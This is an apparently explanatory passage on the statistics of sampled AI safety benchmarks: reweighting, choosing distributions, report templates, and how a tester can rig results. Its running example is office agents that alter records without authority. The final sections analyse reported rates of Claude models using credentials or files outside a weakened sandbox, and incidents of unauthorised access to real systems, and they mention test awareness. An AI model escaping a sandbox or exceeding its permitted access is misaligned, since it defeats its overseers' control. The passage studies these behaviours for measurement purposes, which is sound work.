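Reweighting can change a result drastically. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot money laundering in simulated bank transactions. Of their two full test sets, the one with the higher share of illicit transactions has about a million transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit. Running a model on all of them would be expensive, so they kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and drew 2,502 legitimate ones, each representing about 400 legitimate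 transactions on average.

The scores are F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) with *recall* (the share of illicit transactions that the model flags). A program that flags everything gets an F1 of 50% on the small set, but only 0.25% when the results are reweighted to the full set. The seven language models scored from 0.23% to 0.25% after reweighting, so none did meaningfully better than that program. Qwen3.5-397B came first on the small set. After reweighting, the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B rose from tenth of 14 combinations of model and prompt to first. The gaps are too small to show that either model is better, and the prompts may have handicapped all the models by not clearly identifying the transaction in question.

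Nitarach and colleagues could reweight because they had drawn the legitimate transactions at random, each with a known, nonzero probability of being chosen. For two conventional fraud detectors, the reweighted F1 was typically within 2.6 percentage points of its true value, but the cautious 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide.

Reweighting the results cannot account for environments that the generator never produces. If 2% of the office's tasks arrive as voice messages and the generator writes only text, the runs contain no information about that 2%. X's true rate of breaking the rule could be anywhere from 0.56%, if it never does so on voice messages, to 2.56%, if it always does.

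A high effective sample size doesn't rule this problem out. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reweighted 4,961 samples to estimate the performance of other language-model configurations. In one case, the raw weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the paper warns that the ranking may still be wrong, because the limiting factor is whether the samples cover what the other configurations do.

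#### The range when some of the weight is free

Often the tester has no particular alternative in mind, only a suspicion that the weights are somewhat wrong. The tester can then keep 90% of the usage mix as it is and let the remaining tenth go to any kind of environment. The score becomes

0.9 × θ_P + 0.1 × r_k

and the extremes come from the kinds with the lowest and highest rates. X's score ranges from 0.52% to 3.5%, and Y's from 0.58% to 1.0%. A cautious office might prefer Y on these grounds, even though X is slightly better under the usage mix.

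Both systems would face the same tasks, so one can be safer than the other even though their ranges overlap. X is safer by 0.06 points if the free tenth goes to ordinary tasks, and Y is safer by 2.5 points if it goes to blocked tasks with a deadline.

Machine learning research has formal versions of this check. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) measures a model's performance on the worst group of cases that makes up at least a given share of the data. The worst tenth of the usage mix consists of all the blocked tasks, with and without a deadline, where X breaks the rule 4.8% of the time and Y 1.4%. According to the paper, a guarantee based on the worst group may be overly conservative, because it covers arbitrary groups, including groups of cases that would never occur together in practice.

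Letting only some features vary makes the check less pessimistic. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) searches existing test data for the worst-scoring cases while holding the distribution of chosen features fixed. The office may know from its logs that 10% of tasks are blocked, but not how many of those have deadlines. If the blocked share is fixed at 10% and the frequency of deadlines can vary, X's score ranges from 0.29% to 3.1% and Y's from 0.55% to 0.95%. Y therefore stays below the office's 1% limit however common deadlines are, while X can exceed it.

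### Weights in a benchmark that keeps growing

When many people contribute environments to a benchmark, its weights can change without anyone deciding to change them. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) proposes shared benchmarks of this kind for statistical methods, so that researchers no longer design the tests of their own methods. Anyone can add a method, a data-generating mechanism or a performance measure to a living benchmark, and every method should then be tested under every mechanism.

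The prototype by Bartoš and colleagues covers methods that correct meta-analyses for publication bias, which arises because studies with significant or favourable results are more likely to be published. It combines the conditions of four earlier simulation studies. To rank the methods, the maintainers can average over all the conditions, or average within each study's set of conditions and then across the sets. Bartoš and colleagues point out that a contributor can distort the ranking either way, by adding one set with many similar conditions if every condition counts equally, or by adding several redundant sets if every set counts equally. For example, someone with 500 near-identical deadline scenarios for office agents could gain influence by submitting them as one large set under the first rule, or as many small sets under the second.

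The prototype's published results show how much the choice of distribution can matter. In its *Complete Results*, which cover 1,665 conditions, a method called AK1 has the best average rank for the size of its errors, and another, RoBMA, comes second. On a separate page of *Complete Results* for only one of the four sets, with 504 conditions, RoBMA comes first and AK1 comes 14th of 19. This set has 30% of the weight if every condition counts equally and 25% if every set does. A large enough weight on it would put RoBMA first overall.

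The overall page averages ranks, because the sizes of the errors aren't comparable across sets, while the page for the single set averages the errors themselves. One method, p-uniform*, has an average error of 161 in that set, while no other method's is much above 1. It still comes 11th in the overall ranking, because a method can't rank lower than last however large its error is. An average of ranks would also hide a rare but severe failure in a safety benchmark.

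Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, as the paper discloses, but other researchers designed all the mechanisms. Bartoš and colleagues advise users to look at conditions that match what they can observe about their own data, such as the sample size, rather than choose a method by its overall rank. They then advise checking whether a method still performs adequately under different assumptions about what users can't observe. An office could similarly set the share of blocked tasks from its logs and compare the systems under several assumptions about how persistently a colleague would ask for an exception.

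The choice of weights also affects precision. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives each of its datasets equal weight, including small ones built for this purpose. Weighting the datasets by size instead would make its confidence intervals 56–68% narrower and shrink the top tier for answering questions from 16 models to 4. But most of the weight would then go to existing general datasets, which matter less to a German public office and which models may have seen in training. *MÖVE* therefore keeps the equal weights, so that its results reflect public-sector use, even though they are less precise.

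### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

Real trials can reveal whether simulated environments give the right results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a way to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, which they call SureSim. They test a robot on n real tasks and simulate each of those tasks too. They also run N further simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate of the robot's real performance is

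(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

where f is the score in simulation and Y the score in reality. The first term is the average of the additional simulations. The second is the average difference between reality and simulation in the paired trials, and it corrects the first. If the simulator flatters the robot by ten points on average, the second term will on average subtract ten points.

In one experiment, a robot that had learned to pick up a tomato was tested on other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Badithela and colleagues estimate that simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. With a second robot controller, the reduction was over 20%.

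The saving depends on how well the simulation predicts individual real results. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second. The researchers then repeated the second experiment without the hardest of its four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped. The simulator apparently predicted the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. The usefulness of a simulator can therefore depend on the distribution of environments.

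The method corrects for errors in the simulator but not in the choice of distribution. Its guarantee requires the real and simulated tasks to come from the same stated distribution. Suppose the office had a simulator in which X behaves exactly as it does at work, and drew the simulated tasks in equal thirds. The real and simulated results would agree in every paired trial, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would still be 10.7% instead of 0.57%. The robot experiments met the same-distribution requirement only approximately. The real objects were about 120 mostly toy kitchen items, which the researchers took to represent the real world, and the additional simulated objects came from another collection that they had filtered to resemble the real ones.

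Another difficulty is that X rarely commits violations. The robot failed often, so sixty trials were enough to learn a lot about its failures, but X would most likely commit no violations in sixty real office tasks. If reality and simulation agreed in all sixty, the zero-failure bound would only show that they disagree in fewer than 4.9% of tasks, a limit more than eight times X's estimated violation rate. The office would learn more by counting how many of its real tasks are blocked and how many have a deadline, because it can do that for thousands of past tasks without running X.

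### Whether a chosen average is worth reporting

A sceptic could conclude from this that the average violation rate is worthless. Anyone selling X could pick the 99% mix and advertise a rate less than a third of Y's, and anyone selling Y could pick equal weights to favour Y, even if both stated their distribution openly and drew thousands of environments from it. Leike and Hutter's proofs about intelligence tests show how much the choice of weights can affect the result when nothing limits it.

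The usual reply is that a hand-picked suite, such as the one that gave X 16%, also involves choosing a distribution, but the choice goes unstated. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* makes a similar criticism of well-known capability benchmarks. BIG-bench averages over 204 tasks, many of them unusual by design, so its average doesn't describe typical use. Equal weighting of the scenarios in HELM, another benchmark, rarely matches how people use the models. The paper recommends also publishing, where possible, scores weighted for a few typical uses.

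This reply is correct, but it shows only that a suite is no better. A stated distribution has an advantage because readers can compare the 1% with their own logs, replace it and recalculate the score. They could do the same with a suite if its designers published the results for each kind of environment, but the recalculated score would still cover only the examples of each kind that the designers chose.

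*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) argues that testers of AI agents need the right distribution of behaviours, not just more tests. It proposes choosing scenarios by a formula that rewards coverage, serious consequences and unusual combinations of pressures, and penalises redundancy. This is a sensible way to find many different failures, but the selection depends on four coefficients that someone has to set, and a plain average over the selected scenarios would not estimate how often failures occur in use. To estimate that, a tester would have to record how likely each scenario was to be selected and reweight the results.

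The average is more useful when evidence limits the weights more tightly. The office's log of 1,000 tasks rules out weights of one third each. If the share of blocked tasks with a deadline stays within the range that fits the log, X's score varies by a factor of about two, from 0.43% to 0.82%, rather than by a factor of 73. Every score in that range supports the claim that X stays below 1%. The log doesn't settle whether X or Y is safer, and the tester should not rank them based on a gap of 0.02 points.

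For some environments there is no such evidence. No log records how often an attacker will use a tool that the office hasn't installed yet, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. If X almost always fails under such an attack and hardly ever fails otherwise, its average violation rate is little more than the tester's guess about how often the attack will happen. X's failure rate under attack, and the attack frequency at which the office should stop using X, are then more useful than the average.

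## Writing the report and judging one

An office choosing between X and Y needs to know both systems' percentages and how the tester arrived at them. The template below lists what a report on a sampled benchmark should contain. The last column contains example entries for an invented test, in which the tester drew a fixed number of environments of each kind and ran both systems once in every environment.

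| Item | Why readers need it | Entry for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and population | An average describes only the population behind it | Each system alters records without authority in fewer than 1% of this office's tasks over the next three months |
| Distribution and generator version | Readers can replace the weights only if they know them | Usage mix (90% / 9% / 1%), based on a log of 1,000 tasks; generator version 2.1 |
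| Discarded draws | Discarding draws can change the distribution | 0 ordinary, 278 blocked, 1,500 blocked with a deadline; each replaced by a draw of the same kind |
| Environments and runs | Extra runs in old environments add less than new environments | 6,000 ordinary, 2,500 blocked, 1,500 blocked with a deadline; one run each |
| Average and standard error | Chance alone moves the score | X 0.57% (0.05 points), Y 0.59% (0.08 points) |
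| Results by kind | Readers can apply their own weights | X 0.1%, 2%, 30%; Y 0.5%, 1%, 5% |
| Upper tail of r(e) | An average can hide environments where violations are likely | Worst 1% of environments: X 30%, Y 5% |
| Worst environments found | A search can find failures that the sample missed | A payroll task outside the distribution: X broke the rule in 17 of 20 runs, Y in 2 |
| Judge error | A larger sample doesn't reduce it | Code compared the records; people read every flagged run and 3,000 unflagged runs per system, and found no mistakes |
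| Sensitivity checks | The weights may be wrong | X exceeds 1% if more than 2.4% of tasks are blocked with a deadline, Y if more than 10% are; the ranking flips at 1.08% |

The headline could then be: "X and Y each break the rule in about 0.6% of this office's tasks, and we can't tell from this test which is safer overall. When a blocked task has a deadline, X breaks the rule six times as often as Y." An office that expects more urgent work next year would choose Y. The overall rates alone, 0.57% and 0.59%, would not have given it a reason to.

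The report should print the counts next to the weights. X broke the rule in 506 of its 10,000 runs and Y in 130, so a reader who ignores the weights will calculate violation rates of 5.1% and 1.3%.

The entry on the upper tail requires repeated runs in the same environments, to check whether X's 30% is spread evenly over the tasks with an obstacle and a deadline. For example, the tester could pick 100 of these environments at random and run X another 20 times in each. If X's true rate were 30% in every environment, chance alone would make its share of violations vary between environments with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. A much wider spread would mean that some environments are far more dangerous than others, and the tester should then describe the dangerous ones.

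Bartoš and colleagues suggest summarising a method's performance by its minimum, maximum, mean and median across data-generating mechanisms. If all environments of a kind share a violation rate, X's rate under the usage mix has a median of 0.1% and a maximum of 30%, while Y's has a median of 0.5% and a maximum of 5%. X is therefore safer in a typical task, but Y is safer in the worst ones.

The report should also include runs that crash or time out. Bartoš and colleagues warn that leaving out cases where a method produces no result can bias the comparison in its favour, because those may be mostly difficult cases. Suppose X timed out in 100 of the 1,500 tasks with an obstacle and a deadline, and broke the rule in 420 of the other 1,400. Leaving out the timeouts gives a violation rate of 30%. The true rate could be from 28%, if none of the 100 would have ended in a violation, to 35%, if all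 would have. The tester can report both limits.

### How to rig a sampled benchmark

A tester can follow the template and still mislead. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) showed this by inventing a statistical method with no expected advantage and making it look superior. The method, AINET, predicts yes-or-no outcomes. It modifies the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of less useful variables, by using another method's estimates of which variables matter.

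They first ran an honest comparison, which they *preregistered* by publishing the plan before seeing the results. The plan covered 128 combinations of features such as sample size and number of variables, and four established competitors, including the ordinary elastic net and logistic regression. AINET's predictions were virtually as accurate as the elastic net's and no better than those of logistic regression.

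Pawel and colleagues then changed the study in three steps:

1. They altered the data-generating mechanism, so that only a few variables mattered and one had a curved effect. AINET now beat logistic regression in datasets with few events (cases of the outcome) per variable.
2. They dropped the elastic net from the comparison, because it still did about as well as AINET.
3. They reported only the conditions with few events per variable, where AINET looked best.

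The numbers they kept were all genuine results, and they could have justified every step in a paper. For example, they could have described AINET as a method designed for small samples with many variables, and said they left out the other conditions because journals demand brevity.

Someone selling X could do the same. The seller could alter the mechanism by setting the share of blocked tasks with a deadline at 0.5% instead of 1%, on the grounds that a well-run office has few emergencies. X's average would then be 0.42% and Y's 0.57%. If a third product did better than both, the seller could leave it out as "not comparable". A less visible trick is to tune X's instructions carefully but test Y with its default ones. The seller could also publish only the results for ordinary tasks, where X's rate is 0.1% and Y's is 0.5%, and advertise X as "five times safer in everyday work".

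Random draws also let the seller choose a favourable *seed*, the starting number that determines which draws a computer produces. Pawel and colleagues list this as a questionable practice and note that it can matter a great deal when a study is small. X has an 18% chance of passing the 299-draw test without a violation, so a seller who tries ten seeds has an 86% chance of finding at least one clean sample. The seller can then publish the code and the seed, and anyone who reruns the same environments and stored answers will get the same clean result. The seed matters less in a larger test. With 10,000 draws from the usage mix, the best of ten seeds would typically put X's violation rate at about 0.45% instead of 0.57%.

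The seller could also keep adding environments and stop as soon as X is significantly ahead. If a tester compares two equally safe systems after each of five equal batches, there is about a 14% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level.

Pawel and colleagues list 20 such practices, and stress that researchers rarely use them with bad intentions. People find good reasons for choices that favour their work, and they have many chances to make those choices because simulations are easy to repeat. Bartoš and colleagues quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who wrote in 2001 that "it is very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison".

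### Remedies

#### Registering the plan

Pawel and colleagues recommend writing a protocol, preferably preregistering it, and publishing any later changes with dates and reasons. For X and Y, the protocol would fix the distribution, the competing systems and their instructions, the sample size, the judge, the treatment of failed runs, and the result that counts as a pass. Developers don't always make the pass criterion clear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher result would have crossed it.

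Preregistration is easier to evade in simulations than in medicine. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers can rerun a simulation study until they like the result, and only then write and register a protocol. A seller of X could do the same, although running an AI agent costs more than running most simulations.

One defence against choosing a seed is to take it from a public random number generated after registration, such as a lottery result. A seller who has secretly run the test before will then face new draws. But the secret runs could still have shown the seller which distributions favour X, and new draws from one of those distributions will favour X again.

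#### Separating the testers from the developers

The best protection against a convenient distribution is to have someone else choose it, as in the 2016 causal inference competition. Bartoš and colleagues also suggest "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers with competing interests build the first version of a benchmark together. For example, the sellers of X and Y could both propose kinds of environment, while the office sets the weights from its own logs.

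Independent testers may know too little about a system to set it up well, which disadvantages products they know less well. Each seller could therefore choose the instructions and settings for its own system, within the same budget, and hand over a frozen version. The tester should draw the environments only after receiving both versions, so that neither seller can adjust its system to the sample.

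Analysts can also work without knowing which system is which. Pawel and colleagues suggest keeping the labels of the methods shuffled until the analysis is ready. Analysts deciding whether a strange run counts as a violation could not then favour X, unless they recognised its style.

#### Publishing the generator

Publishing the code lets outsiders check the weights, find errors and run the test on other systems. It also lets developers train on scenarios like those in the test. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, such training improved the score but not behaviour elsewhere.

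A tester can reduce this conflict by publishing in stages. The tester can release the protocol, the features and their probabilities at the start, along with a few hundred example environments. An outside organisation can keep the texts and the simulated colleagues' instructions private until the report appears, and the tester can write new ones for the next round. Readers have to trust that organisation until then, but they can check its work afterwards.

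The tester can also check whether a developer has tuned a system to the public generator, by building a private generator with the same feature probabilities and comparing the system's scores on the two. If X's violation rate is 0.1% on the public generator and 0.57% on the private one, about 2,400 runs on each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap could also arise because the private environments are harder, so the tester should run an older system whose developer had access to neither generator. If that system scores the same on both, tuning is the more likely explanation for X's gap.

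### Reading the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In one of its tests, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

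#### Where the scenarios come from

The figures probably come from Siren, a test that two Anthropic researchers described two weeks later. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that each scenario gives the model a routine task in a sandbox with an intentional weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. They share 26 sandboxes, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*.

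However, the rates in the reports on Siren are lower than those in the release coverage. Loupia gives 0.6% to 1.6% for recent Claude models and 25.8% for Mythos 5. A different denominator could explain this. If Mythos 5 reached outside the sandbox in 66% of the scenarios, then misuse in 25.8% of all scenarios would be misuse in 39% of the scenarios where it got out. Faisal reports that recent models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, and 3.1% of that is about 0.7% to 1.0%, which is within Loupia's range. But Anthropic may instead have changed the scenarios or the judge between the two sets of results. A reader comparing 3.1% with a later figure needs to know the denominator and the version of the test.

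#### The gap of 0.2 points

Suppose Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on separate, independent scenarios, n for each model. The variance of the estimated gap would be

(0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / n = 0.062 / n

With 1,700 scenarios per model, the 95% margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, six times the 0.2-point gap. Shrinking the margin to 0.2 points would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would take about 122,000.

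Using the same scenarios for both models helps, but not enough. Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in about 53 of the 1,700 scenarios (3.1%) and Opus 5.5 in about 56 (3.3%). In the case most favourable to Mythos 5.2, its 53 were all among Opus 5.5's 56, so the models differed in three scenarios. If each model were equally likely to be the one that misbehaved when they differed, the same model would misbehave in all three one time in four. The figures therefore give no good reason to call Mythos 5.2 safer than Opus 5.5 on this test.

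The gap between 3.1% and 39% is so large that about thirty independent scenarios per model would reveal it more than nine times in ten. Siren's scenarios aren't fully independent, since each sandbox has about 65 of them on average. If outcomes in the same sandbox have a correlation ρ, and each sandbox has m scenarios, the effective number of scenarios is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.05 between results from the same sandbox, 1,700 scenarios provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. This makes the comparison with Opus 5.5 even less precise, but 400 is still far more than the comparison with Mythos 5 requires. Even if each of the 26 sandboxes counted as a single result, they would probably be enough to show the difference from Mythos 5.

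#### What follows for use

Mythos 5.2 therefore misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5 in this set of tempting scenarios. The result is useful to anyone worried about what a model will do when its sandbox has a hole. It doesn't give the rate of misuse in ordinary use, where most tasks may have neither a hole nor a temptation to exploit one. If one task in 10,000 had both, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would misuse outside resources in about three tasks per million. If one task in 100 had both, it would do so in 310 tasks per million.

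The press coverage also confused leaving the sandbox with what the model did with things outside it. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, suggests that the model leaves its sandbox less often, but the 3.1% figure describes what it did with things outside. In Siren, recent models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios, which is the more relevant rate for a company that wants its agents to stay inside.

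How often a model reaches outside its sandbox depends heavily on the environment. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment lowered the rate by up to 96%. These included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses. A 96% reduction would turn a rate of 30% into 1.2%, so the average over a company's sandboxes could lie anywhere between these two figures, depending on how many have such measures.

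The figures don't show why misuse became rarer. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved in general, or its training may have covered situations like these. It may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. cheema complains that the system card's wording makes it hard to tell how often the model showed such awareness in Anthropic's audits. New scenarios in sandboxes that Anthropic didn't build would help to separate these explanations, especially if the scenarios were as hard as possible to tell from real work.

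The three figures also leave out Mythos 5.1, whose results Anthropic published on 1 September, between Mythos 5 and 5.2. Without its rate, a reader can't tell which release brought the improvement. Opus 5.5, whose system card is dated 22 September, already had a similarly low rate, so the change was probably not specific to Mythos 5.2.

### Other reports from 2026

A large denominator doesn't necessarily make a violation rate meaningful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. After an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the cases, the company searched roughly 481 million. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents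 and no others of similar or worse severity.

The company deliberately searched broadly, including training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so most of the 481 million transcripts may have offered no chance of such an incident. Dividing four by 481 million could therefore give a misleadingly low rate, less than one in 100 million. The four cases are also related, because all of them happened in tests from the same outside partner, which told the models that they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected them.

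The assessment contains evidence about the search's sensitivity, because the search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. That evidence is weak, since a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The company's account of what the first scan missed is therefore as useful to a reader as the total of 481 million.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the value of reporting different kinds of request separately. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. A single security score would have combined an improvement and a problem. The executive summary is inconsistent about uncertainty. It describes a slight drop in election integrity results as "within the margin of error", but calls the rate of harmless responses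 to single messages "slightly lower" without saying whether that could be chance.

In its earlier card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported an incident alongside the rate of under 0.01% from monitored use. An outside tester had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Reporting both tells readers that the model could do this and helps keep them from thinking it common.

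A report should also state who had influence over it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, opens its summary of tests on Mythos 5.2 with a note on independence. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary also states that the observations date from 23 September and rest on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", the name METR uses in its later and better-informed assessment. These details let a reader judge how far the conclusions apply to the model that Anthropic released in November. A report on X should state which version the tester ran, who paid for the test, and whether the seller could change the text.
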